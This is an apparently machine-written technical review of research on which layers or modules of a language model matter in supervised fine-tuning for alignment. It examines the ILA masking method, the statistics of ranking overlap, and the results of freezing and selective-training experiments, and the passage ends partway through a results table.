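# Which layers matter when a language model is fine-tuned for alignment

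## Layers, modules and supervised fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it is a poor assistant and may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. During post-training, developers change the weights again so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts paired with good responses. Researchers who study SFT often call it "alignment".

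Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, and several groups have studied whether it needs to. In the best-known study, *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that training between 10 and 30% of a model's weight matrices came close to the results of training them all. Other groups report that the effect of fine-tuning is in the middle of the network. These claims are hard to compare because the studies define layers, alignment and importance differently.

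### Blocks and modules

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of identically designed blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector it received. After the last block, an output matrix converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

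The attention part moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by the first three gives a query (W_q), a key (W_k) and a value (W_v). The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value is passed to the first token, and the fourth matrix, W_o, maps the resulting mixture back into the main vector. The feed-forward part handles each token separately. In Llama models it has three matrices: W_up and W_gate each expand the vector, the block combines the two results entry by entry, and W_down shrinks the product to the original size.

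Each block of Llama 2-7B has seven matrices, so its 32 blocks have 224, and the output matrix makes 225. Shi and colleagues call each of these matrices a layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses "layer" for a whole block, and so would count 32 in the same model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) also works with depth, and places each layer on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. "Block" is a clearer name for the repeated unit, and "module" for a single matrix.

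Whether a study counts modules or blocks affects what its result means. Ten per cent of 225 modules is about 22. Those 22 could fill three neighbouring blocks or be spread across 22 different blocks, and only the first arrangement would show that alignment happens at a particular depth. A share of modules also differs from a share of weights, since a feed-forward matrix in Llama 2-7B holds about 2.7 times as many weights as an attention matrix. A study that treats blocks as units cannot detect differences inside a block. Shi and colleagues saw signs of such a difference in a pilot experiment on Llama 2-7B. Training only the feed-forward modules gave 3.41 on a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, compared with 3.45 for training everything and 3.31 for training attention alone. These scores differ by at most 0.14 points, so they are at most a hint that the type of module matters.

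### Fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

A training example for SFT is a prompt x with a response y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training lowers the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where θ stands for all the weights, y_<t for the response tokens before position t, and the sum runs over every token of every response. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. If training lifts the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to 1.02.

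Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the model. At each step, the training program computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight starts at 0.40 and has a gradient of 2, a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.38. If the weight ends training at 0.31, its update is 0.31 − 0.40 = −0.09. A module's update is the matrix of these differences for all its weights.

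Freezing a weight means not updating it during training. Take two weights, 0.40 and 0.70, with gradients of 2 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.01. One step of full fine-tuning moves them to 0.38 and 0.71, but if the second weight is frozen, it stays at 0.70. From the next step on, the first weight generally has a different gradient than it would have had under full fine-tuning, because the second weight has not changed. Training with frozen weights therefore generally gives a different result from training all the weights and then resetting some to their original values. The weights still being trained can compensate for the updates that the frozen ones did not receive.

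Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way to train. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and learns its update as a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + β·B·A.

Here β is a fixed scaling number. If B is the column (0.2, 0.4), A is the row (1, 3) and β = 0.5, then the product B·A has rows (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 1.2), and multiplying it by β gives an update with rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). If W₀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding the update gives a new matrix with rows (1.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 1.6). The second row of the update is twice the first because the method restricts what the update can be. When B has a single column and A a single row (rank one), every row of the update is a multiple of every other. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

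LoRA doesn't reduce the number of trained parameters for a matrix this small. But a query projection in Llama 2-7B has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, the setting that Shi and colleagues used, A and B together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. LoRA can do this in every module at once, so training few parameters is different from training few layers, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices and froze the feed-forward parts, for simplicity and to train fewer parameters. In the 2024 pilot, however, the feed-forward half of the block did better.

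### What the studies measure as alignment

In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system pursues what people intend it to. The word covers much less in work on layers, so Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* and write that a model is "adapted" to a task. In practice, alignment in work on layers means a score on some test, and the tests differ a good deal.

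One kind of evaluation tests conversation. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade replies to the Vicuna prompts, which are single questions, and to MT-Bench, which has exchanges of several turns. They also ran MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to check that fine-tuning did no damage. They expected no gain on these two because the base model had already learned the material. A second kind tests instruction following, as in IFEval, where success can be verified automatically. A third tests refusal. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used AdvBench, a collection of harmful questions, and measured a harm score of 3.84 for the Llama 2-7B base model and 1.00 for Meta's chat version.

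Some studies rely mainly on tests of mathematics or knowledge. Zhao and colleagues base their case for training the middle blocks largely on accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a smaller check on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test. Harada and colleagues combine twelve benchmarks covering maths, code, knowledge, exams and conversation. A gain on GSM8K is good evidence of improvement on word problems but provides little evidence about refusals.

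The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3-8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples, then gave both the GSM8K test. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chat-trained copy in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy in 0.24%. GPT grading still has some value, since the judge agreed with the accuracy scores on questions that need several steps of fact-finding. However, a high grade may reflect an answer's style more than its correctness, and the main results on important modules rest partly on such grades.

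### Why researchers expected a concentrated effect

Much of this work draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 chosen examples, 750 from online forums and 250 written by hand. Human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and they tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Safety was a small part of the experiment, with 13 training examples of full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

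Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) offered more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They took answers from an aligned model, gave the base model the same text up to each position, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and words of apology and refusal. These figures can understate how much alignment changed the model, because the base model sees the aligned model's earlier words at every position, and after an opening apology the rest of a refusal is easy to predict. A few shifted tokens can also decide whether a harmful request gets an answer.

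Shi and colleagues drew on both papers when they proposed that alignment significantly affects only certain components. The conjecture was reasonable, but it does not follow from the hypothesis, because a change of style could come from small adjustments in all 225 modules.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands, roughly following a power law. Harada and colleagues trained ten base models under matched conditions and saw no substantial gains from the LIMA examples over equally sized samples from two other instruction datasets.

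Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all the blocks of a Llama 2 base model and trained only a change to the output matrix, to make the model's predictions match the chat version's. This change recovered all of the improvement on AdvBench and ToxiGen, and on average 58% of the gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. How superficial alignment looks depends on the test, and refusing plainly harmful questions is among the more superficial parts.

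The most recent treatment replaces "superficial" with a quantity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

In this form the hypothesis is that many tasks that are very complex without a pretrained model become simple with one. The program may contain training data, LoRA weights or a prompt, so the measure allows several older arguments to be compared on one scale. No one can compute C exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, which they count as support for the hypothesis. They also found that training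 only the output matrix, as Chen and colleagues did, gives neither short programs nor high accuracy on GSM8K. However, their measure concerns how much information adaptation needs, not where in the network the changes are made. A short program may be a prompt, which changes no weights, or a small set of LoRA weights that changes every module.

Interpretability research has added evidence about where behaviours are located in a model, mostly for refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that some refusal behaviour appears modular in particular models, but that the evidence does not establish that post-training affects only style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

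### Three senses of importance

Even when studies use the same unit and the same test, an "important" layer can mean three things. Its weights may change the most during training. Training it alone, with all other layers frozen, may be enough. Or restoring its old weights after full training may lower the score.

A toy model shows that the layer whose weights change most doesn't necessarily contribute most to the result. Suppose a model has three layers, A, B and C, and a score that starts at 0, with a target of 10. Each layer adds a fixed number of points to the score per unit of weight change, up to a ceiling, and this rate differs between layers. Suppose that training all three together changes A by 10 units, B by 1 and C by 4. If A and B each add 1 point and C adds 8, the score reaches the target.

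| Layer | Points per unit of change | Ceiling | Change when all train together | Best score when trained alone | Score after undoing its change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

A changes most during fine-tuning, B is the only one that is enough when trained alone, and undoing C's changes does the most harm. B hardly changes in joint training because C has already produced most of the needed effect, but B can produce all of it when the others are frozen. In real networks, every block works on the output of the blocks before it, and contributions do not simply add. Two layers may also be redundant, so that undoing either one does little harm but undoing both does a lot.

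The published methods address different senses of importance. Shi and colleagues start from a fully trained model and learn a mask to find updates they can discard, which is close to the third sense. They later retrain only the top-ranked modules, which tests the second. Zhao and colleagues collected evidence of all three kinds on related models, and the results differed. Weights changed most near the output, training worked best in the middle layers, and exchanging groups of blocks between the base and fine-tuned models barely changed the scores.

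## Ranking modules by a learned mask

Shi and colleagues used ILA ("Identify the Important Layers for Alignment") to choose the 10 to 30% of modules that they trained. They published the method in October 2024 and revised the paper in April 2025. ILA first fine-tunes the whole model, then ranks the modules by an estimate of how much each one's update contributes to the result. The ranking covers 225 modules in both Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size and design.

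### From a trained model to a ranking

In the first stage, Shi and colleagues train LoRA updates for every module until the loss stops moving. They call a model ε-stable at iteration T if, from then on, no single training step changes the average loss on the dataset by ε or more:

|E[L(θ_{t+1})] − E[L(θ_t)]| < ε for every t > T.

Here θ_t stands for all the weights after t steps. The condition covers every later step, so nobody can check it during a run. In practice, it means the loss curve has gone flat. A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean training has found the best weights. Shi and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero, and very small steps change the loss very little wherever the weights are.

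In the second stage, they hold the original weights and the LoRA updates fixed and train one new number per module, its importance score s_i. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a fraction between 0 and 1, and the module applies that fraction of its update:

W_i = W_{i,0} + β·σ(s_i)·B_i·A_i.

A score of 4 keeps 98% of a module's update, 1 keeps 73%, 0 keeps 50% and −4 keeps 2%. Gradient descent adjusts all 225 scores together to lower the training loss on the same dataset. The modules are then ranked by their final scores.

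The chain rule shows what makes a score rise or fall. The gradient of the loss with respect to one score is

∂L/∂s_i = σ(s_i)·(1 − σ(s_i))·Σ g_w·u_w,

where the sum runs over the module's weights, g_w is the loss gradient for weight w and u_w is that weight's full update. Take a module with two weights, whose updates are −0.09 and 0.05 and whose gradients are 2 and −1. Both updates point in the direction that lowers the loss, and the sum is −0.18 − 0.05 = −0.23. At a score of 1 the factor in front is 0.197, so the gradient is −0.045, and one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the score to 1.045. Had both gradients had the opposite sign, the score would have fallen by the same amount. At a score of 4 the sigmoid is nearly flat and the factor is only 0.018, so the same step would move the score from 4 to 4.004.

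With 32 examples per batch, Shi and colleagues measured 5.3 seconds per iteration for this stage on Llama 2-7B, compared with 6.7 seconds for ordinary LoRA training. They ran it for 128 batches on each dataset, or about 11 minutes. At that batch size the scores depend on 4,096 examples, which is about four passes through the 1,000 examples of LIMA but only 8% of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The first stage takes most of the time, so it matters how early that stage can stop.

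Since the scores minimise the training loss, a high score means that a module's update helps the model reproduce the example responses. That doesn't directly show that the update improves conversation or makes refusals more reliable, and on a small dataset the update might do neither. For LIMA, Shi and colleagues trained the LoRA version of Llama 2-7B for 20 passes over the data, enough repetition that some of the update may store particular responses. A module that stored them would also score highly. Computing the second-stage loss on held-out examples would remove much of this ambiguity.

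### The missing limit on the number of modules

The formal definition of importance is stricter than the problem that the algorithm solves. In the definition, each module has a mask value γ_i of exactly 0 or 1, so the model either keeps its update or discards it, and the best mask is

γ = argmin L(θ₀ + γ ⊙ Δθ), subject to ‖γ‖ < H,

where Δθ is the set of all updates, ⊙ multiplies each update by its mask value, and H limits how many modules can keep their updates. An important module is then one that belongs to the best small set.

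No one could test every mask, because 225 modules allow 2^225, or about 5 × 10^67, combinations. Replacing the zeros and ones with sigmoids, a common relaxation, makes gradient descent possible, but the relaxed problem no longer includes H. Shi and colleagues minimise the loss over the scores, with no limit on the number of modules kept and no penalty for keeping one. Their written algorithm lists "the number of insignificant layers K" among its inputs, but none of its steps uses K.

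Leaving out the limit on how many modules keep their updates can change which module ranks first. Suppose a base model has a loss of 2.0 and three modules have useful updates. A's update alone lowers the loss to 1.5, and so does B's, but their effects overlap, so together they lower it only to 1.4. C's update lowers the loss by a further 0.3 regardless of the others. If only one module may keep its update, A or B is the best choice, giving a loss of 1.5 compared with 1.7 for C. With no limit, it is best to keep all three, for a loss of 1.1. A search that starts with all three updates nearly in full then ranks C first, because removing C's update would raise the loss by 0.3, while removing A's or B's would raise it by only 0.1. The version with the limit is the one that matches the question of which few modules are enough.

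Without a limit, a score falls only if the module's update raises the loss. If every update lowers the loss even slightly, every score keeps rising throughout the optimisation, since a sigmoid never reaches 1. The ranking then reflects how far each score had risen after 128 batches.

If the first stage had reached a true minimum, scaling one module's whole update slightly up or down would barely change the loss, because LoRA could have made the same adjustment by rescaling B. At a mask of all ones, the scores would therefore receive almost no gradient. Most of the signal that makes them climb has to come from the starting score, which shrinks every update at the outset, by 2% if the score starts at 4 and by 27% if it starts at 1. Gradient descent then most quickly restores the updates whose missing part most increases the loss, given that all the others have shrunk too. This is a reasonable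 measure of sensitivity, but it depends on the starting score and differs from the definition, in which a module loses its whole update.

The method also doesn't determine how many modules are important. Shi and colleagues choose the cutoff themselves, counting the top 75% of modules as important when comparing rankings and the top 10, 20 or 30% when training small subsets.

### The stability theorem

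Shi and colleagues offer a theorem to justify starting the second stage at any point after the loss has settled. It assumes that the loss changes at a rate of at most L₁ as the weights move, that the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L₂, and that the weights as a whole never exceed a size Q. It also assumes that after iteration T one training step moves the weights by at most R·ε. Now take the model at two consecutive iterations, t and t+1, give both the same starting mask, and apply one step of gradient descent to each mask, with step size η. The two resulting masks, γ′_t and γ′_{t+1}, satisfy

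‖γ′_t − γ′_{t+1}‖ ≤ η·(Q·L₂ + L₁)·R·ε.

In the proof, both masks start from the same values, so after one step they can differ only as much as their gradients do. Each gradient is the product of a quantity that depends on the weights and the slope of the loss at those weights. The weights barely move between t and t+1, so neither factor changes much. These two small changes give the two terms in the bracket, so the masks are close if ε is small.

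The theorem is correct, but it covers only one step. The actual procedure runs for 128 batches, and small differences between the two masks can grow along the way. If each step could enlarge an existing difference by 5%, 128 steps could enlarge it about 500 times. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its bound assumes that both masks start from the same point, which is no longer true after the first step.

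It also compares neighbouring iterations, whereas the practical question is whether a ranking taken after a quarter of training matches one taken at the end, hundreds of small weight movements later. Even when two sets of scores are close, their order can differ. Scores of 2.001 and 2.000 in one run may become 2.000 and 2.001 in the next, which hardly changes the mask but swaps two places in the ranking. Finally, it assumes that the weights move only slightly. A flat loss doesn't guarantee this, since weights can drift a long way through a region where the loss is constant.

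So the theorem doesn't show that final rankings agree, even within a single training run, and it doesn't cover different datasets, seeds or starting scores. The evidence for a stable ranking comes from experiments.

### How much two rankings overlap

Shi and colleagues repeated the procedure under different conditions and compared the resulting top 75% sets by their Jaccard overlap, the number of modules in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

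J(S₁, S₂) = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|.

Across LIMA, Alpaca-GPT4 and No Robots (10,000 examples written by human annotators), the overlap between important layers ranged from 0.90 to 0.91 for Llama 2-7B and from 0.89 to 0.93 for Mistral-7B. The paper's statement that important layers overlap by nearly 90% despite large differences between datasets is based on these figures.

A Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Statisticians faced this problem in feature selection, where a program picks the most useful variables from a table and researchers want to know whether it would pick the same ones again. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call such a program unstable if a small change in the data leads to a large change in the chosen subset. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*,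 proposed a stability measure that corrects for chance. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) describes the lack of such a correction as a major drawback of a measure that extends the Jaccard index. A simpler remedy is to report the expected value for random subsets beside the observed one, as *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) does for methods that pick columns from a matrix.

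The expected value is easy to work out here. If two random sets each hold a share p of all the modules, a given module is in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore approximately

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

For p = 0.75 this gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. Two random selections of three quarters of the modules would usually have an overlap between 0.56 and 0.65. Shi and colleagues explain that a value of 0 indicates no overlap, but when each set contains 169 of the 225 modules, the value can't fall below about 0.50 because the sets must share at least 113 modules. The usable range of the scale is therefore 0.60 to 1, and much of the apparent agreement at 0.90 comes from the size of the sets.

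Rankings from different datasets agree far more than they would by chance on which modules matter least. With 225 modules, the top 75% is about 169 and the bottom quarter is 56. An overlap of 0.90 means that the two top sets share 160 modules and together cover 178. The remaining 47 are in the bottom quarter of both rankings, which is 84% of the 56 modules there. Chance alone would give 14 of 56, or 25%.

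Kuncheva's kind of correction gives a similar reading. With r modules in common, k modules in each set and d modules in all, the consistency index in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) is

I = (r·d − k²) / (k·(d − k)).

It is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for random ones. For r = 160, k = 169 and d = 225, it is 0.79. The following table shows both conversions for all the comparisons within one model. The first column of figures comes from Shi and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from it.

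| What differs between the two rankings | Jaccard overlap, top 75% | Bottom quarter in common | Index corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.89–0.93 | 82–89% | 0.77–0.85 |
| Random seed | 0.91–0.92 | 86–87% | 0.81–0.83 |
| Stage of training, from 25% onwards | 0.90–0.93 | 84–89% | 0.79–0.85 |
| Starting score | 0.78–0.88 | 63–81% | 0.50–0.74 |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | 0.76–0.86 | 59–77% | 0.45–0.70 |
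| 1% of training or a later stage | 0.69–0.70 | 45–47% | 0.26–0.29 |
| Two random choices | 0.60 | 25% | 0 |

On Llama 2-7B with LIMA, three seeds gave overlaps of 0.91 to 0.92, a baseline for how much the ranking varies by chance. Shi and colleagues describe these as seeds for optimising the mask, so the comparison may leave out variation from retraining the LoRA updates. That variation can't be large, though, because each new dataset required a new training run and the overlaps on the same model were still 0.90 to 0.91. Switching datasets altered the ranking little more than switching seeds did, which is the paper's best evidence for its claim that the ranking is consistent.

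The training-stage figures come from a single run on LIMA. After 1% of training, the ranking shared 45 to 47% of its bottom quarter with later rankings, which is better than chance but far from settled. The model had barely begun to learn, because 1% of 20 passes over 1,000 examples is only about 200 examples, and the learning rate was still warming up to its full value during that period. From 25% onwards, the rankings agreed with one another about as well as rankings from two seeds did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the first stage can stop after 25 to 50% of training, and the figures support that for LIMA. However, the rankings are not independent, because each stage continued training from the previous stage's weights. A quarter of the run would also be a different amount of learning for a larger dataset with fewer passes.

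Random selection is also a lenient baseline, because any preference for one type of module raises the overlap. Suppose a method always put the 96 feed-forward matrices and the output matrix in the top set and filled the remaining 72 places at random from the 128 attention matrices. Two runs would share those 97 modules and, on average, about 40 attention matrices, for an overlap of 0.69. This matches the overlap between 1% of training and later stages, though the method uses only the type of each module. Such a preference is plausible for ILA, because the gradient of a score is a sum over all the weights in a module, and feed-forward matrices are larger. It would not explain an overlap of 0.90, but part of the agreement could reflect the type and size of the modules more than anything about alignment data.

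### What moves the ranking

In the table, the starting score and the way of training the updates change the ranking more than the choice of dataset does.

The April 2025 revision reports the test of starting scores, again for Llama 2-7B on LIMA. The top sets had an overlap of 0.88 for starting scores of 1 and 2, 0.83 for 2 and 4, and 0.78 for 1 and 4. The rankings from 1 and 4 share 63% of the bottom quarter, whereas those from any two datasets share at least 82%. The starting score carries no information about alignment. It sets how much of every update is missing when the second stage begins and how steep the sigmoid is at that point. The sigmoid is 11 times as steep at 1 as at 4, so plain gradient descent moves the scores much further in 128 batches when they start at 1, although an optimiser that rescales its steps would even this out. The overlaps fit this explanation, since the rankings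 from the two most distant starting scores overlap least. Anyone who reuses a published ranking therefore needs to know which starting score was used.

Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning changes the ranking about as much, with an overlap of 0.76 to 0.86 between the two. LoRA's low-rank limit may cause training to distribute the same change in behaviour differently across the modules. An ILA ranking therefore describes one way of fine-tuning a model. This qualifies the idea that a model has a fixed set of modules for alignment, since such a set should not depend much on the training method.

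Even so, these rankings agree far more than chance would predict, and the least similar pair still shares 59% of the bottom quarter. Some modules seem to rank low under every setting, while others move in and out of the low-ranked group. Shi and colleagues used a similar idea when they froze only the modules that ranked low on all three datasets. Requiring modules to rank low across starting scores and training methods would have excluded more of the unstable ones, because those are the settings that change the rankings.

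The pattern also affects how to interpret the agreement across datasets. Shi and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that alignment gives a model similar capabilities whatever the data, in line with the view that fine-tuning mostly changes style. That could explain the similar rankings, since all three datasets teach a model to answer instructions. But the rankings would also agree if they mostly reflected the pretrained weights and the method's settings, which stayed the same across datasets. Learning a ranking on text unrelated to assistants, such as encyclopaedia pages, would help distinguish the two explanations. If that ranking also overlapped with the others at 0.90, the rankings would provide little information about alignment in particular.

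Two models can also have high scores for the same modules without having learned the same capabilities. Suppose training on one dataset raises a weight in a module by 0.1 because the responses are long, and training on another lowers it by 0.1 because the responses are short. If each update greatly lowers the training loss on its own dataset, the module gets a high score in both runs even though the models have learned opposite habits. This happens because the mask multiplies an update without recording its direction. Comparing the updates, or swapping them between the two models, would test more directly whether the models learned the same thing.

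Layer rankings also depend on how importance is defined. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, cite ILA's overlaps as an example of stability within a single method and argue that different methods pick out different layers. They ranked whole blocks by "necessity", the rise in loss when the pretrained model skips a block, and by "plasticity", the size of the block's LoRA update after fine-tuning. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions, with early blocks the most necessary and late blocks the most plastic.

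ILA's mask removes only what fine-tuning added, whereas skipping a block removes what the model learned in pretraining. ILA also differs from measuring the size of an update, because the loss doesn't necessarily depend on a large update. The results of Abbes and colleagues therefore don't show that ILA's ranking is wrong, but they do show that a repeatable ranking isn't necessarily correct, because two repeatable measures can disagree.

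### The top of the ranking

A more serious limitation is that Shi and colleagues report overlaps only for the top 75% of modules, or equivalently the bottom quarter, whereas the best-known claim is about the top 10 to 30%.

An overlap of 0.90 between the top 75% sets is compatible with almost any overlap between the top 10% sets. In Llama 2-7B, the top 10% is 22 modules and the top 75% is 169. If a second dataset moved the first 22 modules to places 101 to 122, the top 75% sets would still be identical, with an overlap of 1.00, but the overlap of the top 10% would be 0. The evidence supports agreement about which modules can be left alone, but it doesn't show whether the method would choose the same top 10% on a second dataset.

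The ranking may also be less certain at the top, because the sigmoid is nearly flat for high scores. A score of 5 keeps 99.3% of an update and a score of 6 keeps 99.8%, so two modules with these scores could be far apart in the ranking even though their masks are almost the same. Whether this happens depends on how far the scores spread out during the second stage.

Small sets would make a more demanding test, because they overlap less by chance. The expected chance overlap, p/(2 − p), is 0.05 for the top 10%, 0.11 for the top 20% and 0.18 for the top 30%. Two random sets of 22 modules would share about two. If the rankings from two datasets shared ten, the Jaccard overlap would be 0.29, well below 0.90 but nearly six times the chance value. The test needs no new training, since anyone with the scores from the existing runs could compute the overlap at every cut.

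Another option is to compare whole rankings, which avoids choosing a cutoff. *ShapLoRA* (2026) uses random masking to score the individual ranks within LoRA updates, then compares the results from three random seeds using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The pairwise correlations were 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99. These figures don't show whether ShapLoRA is steadier than ILA, because the two studies rank different things and use different measures, Spearman correlation and Jaccard overlap. A correlation over the full list can also hide some disagreement among the first few entries, but it reflects the order within the top 75%, which ILA's published overlaps ignore.

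For the top 10 to 30% of modules, Shi and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, which is how well a model performs when only those modules are trained.

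## Training only the top-ranked modules

Shi and colleagues test their rankings in two ways, starting again from the base model each time. In the freezing test, they leave the lowest-ranked quarter of the modules unchanged and train the rest, which can show that some modules are better left alone. In the selective test, they train only the top 10, 20 or 30%, which provides evidence on the much stronger claim that training a few modules is enough.

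### Freezing the lowest quarter

Shi and colleagues ran the freezing test on Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. These are the MT-Bench scores for two of the training datasets:

| Model and training method | LIMA, all modules | LIMA, lowest quarter frozen | Alpaca-GPT4, all modules | Alpaca-GPT4, lowest quarter frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, full | 3.71 | 3.85 | 3.72 | 3.85 |
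| Llama 2-7B, LoRA | 3.45 | 3.72 | 3.80 | 3.99 |
| Mistral-7B, full | 4.63 | 4.77 | 4.78 | 4.91 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.89 | 5.02 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, full | 5.12 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.42 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, LoRA | 4.79 | 4.93 | 5.43 | 5.55 |

All twelve scores rose, ten of them by 0.10 to 0.14 points. The Vicuna scores also rose in all twelve cases, by 0.04 to 0.28. MMLU rose in eleven of the twelve cases, by at most about one percentage point, and HellaSwag rose in ten.

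The gains are small, and Shi and colleagues give no error bars. They averaged three evaluations, which reduces the randomness in the grading but doesn't show how much the score would change with a new training seed or a different set of questions. MT-Bench has only 80 questions. If the difference between two models' grades had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than all but one of the gains in the table.

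Noise alone would rarely push all 24 conversation scores in the same direction, though. The comparisons aren't independent, since they share questions and a method, but freezing some modules probably helps a little, possibly because training fewer weights limits overfitting. Overfitting is a real risk when a run makes 20 passes over 1,000 examples, and freezing almost any quarter of the modules would limit it. All 48 comparisons are with training everything, so they can't show that ILA chose the right modules to freeze.

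Shi and colleagues compared ILA with other ways of choosing which modules to train in one setting, LoRA training of Llama 2-7B on No Robots. On MT-Bench, ILA scored 4.15 and training every module scored 3.98. Freezing two different random sets of modules gave 3.96 and 3.89. Freezing the same number of modules at the input end gave 3.71, and at the output end 3.99. ILA also had the best MMLU score (45.78, compared with 43.98 to 44.61 for the others) and the best Vicuna score (5.90, compared with 5.58 to 5.78). One of the random sets scored slightly higher than ILA on HellaSwag.

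This is the best evidence that the ranking contains useful information, but the comparison used only two random sets. If ILA's choice were no better than a random one, it would still have a one in three chance of scoring highest.

The paper's main results also list a score of 4.33, instead of 4.15, for what appears to be the same run. This 0.18-point gap is slightly larger than ILA's 0.17-point gain over training everything. If the two scores come from separate training or grading runs, repeating the experiment can change a score by as much as the gain itself. If one is a copying error, the size of the gain is uncertain.

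The mismatch is larger for Mistral-7B trained on LIMA with its own ranking, which has an MT-Bench score of 4.69 in one table and 5.38 in another. The second table lists GPT-4 as the grader instead of GPT-4o, which may explain the difference, although the Vicuna scores in the two tables are almost identical (6.98 and 6.99).

Shi and colleagues also trained on LIMA using module rankings learned from other datasets. LIMA's own ranking gave a score of 5.38, while rankings from No Robots and Alpaca-GPT4 gave 5.34 and 5.21. Freezing only the modules that ranked low on all three datasets gave 5.44. They conclude that combining datasets makes the choice of modules more robust, but a lead of 0.06 over LIMA's own ranking is too small to support that.

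### Training 10, 20 or 30%

The best-known result comes from training Mistral-7B on No Robots with LoRA. The table also includes the 75% run from the freezing test and a run with Mistral's modules chosen using Llama 2-7B's ranking.

| Modules trained | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.95 | 62.90 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
| Top 75% | 62.14 | 62.80 | 6.42 | 4.87 |
| Top 30% | 61.89 | 62.79 | 6.27 | 4.75 |
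| Top 20% | 61.83 | 62.16 | 6.12 | 4.53 |
| Top 10% | 62.09 | 61.94 | 5.99 | 4.39 |
| 30%, using Llama 2-7B's ranking | 61.77 | 63.16 | 6.11 | 4.60 |

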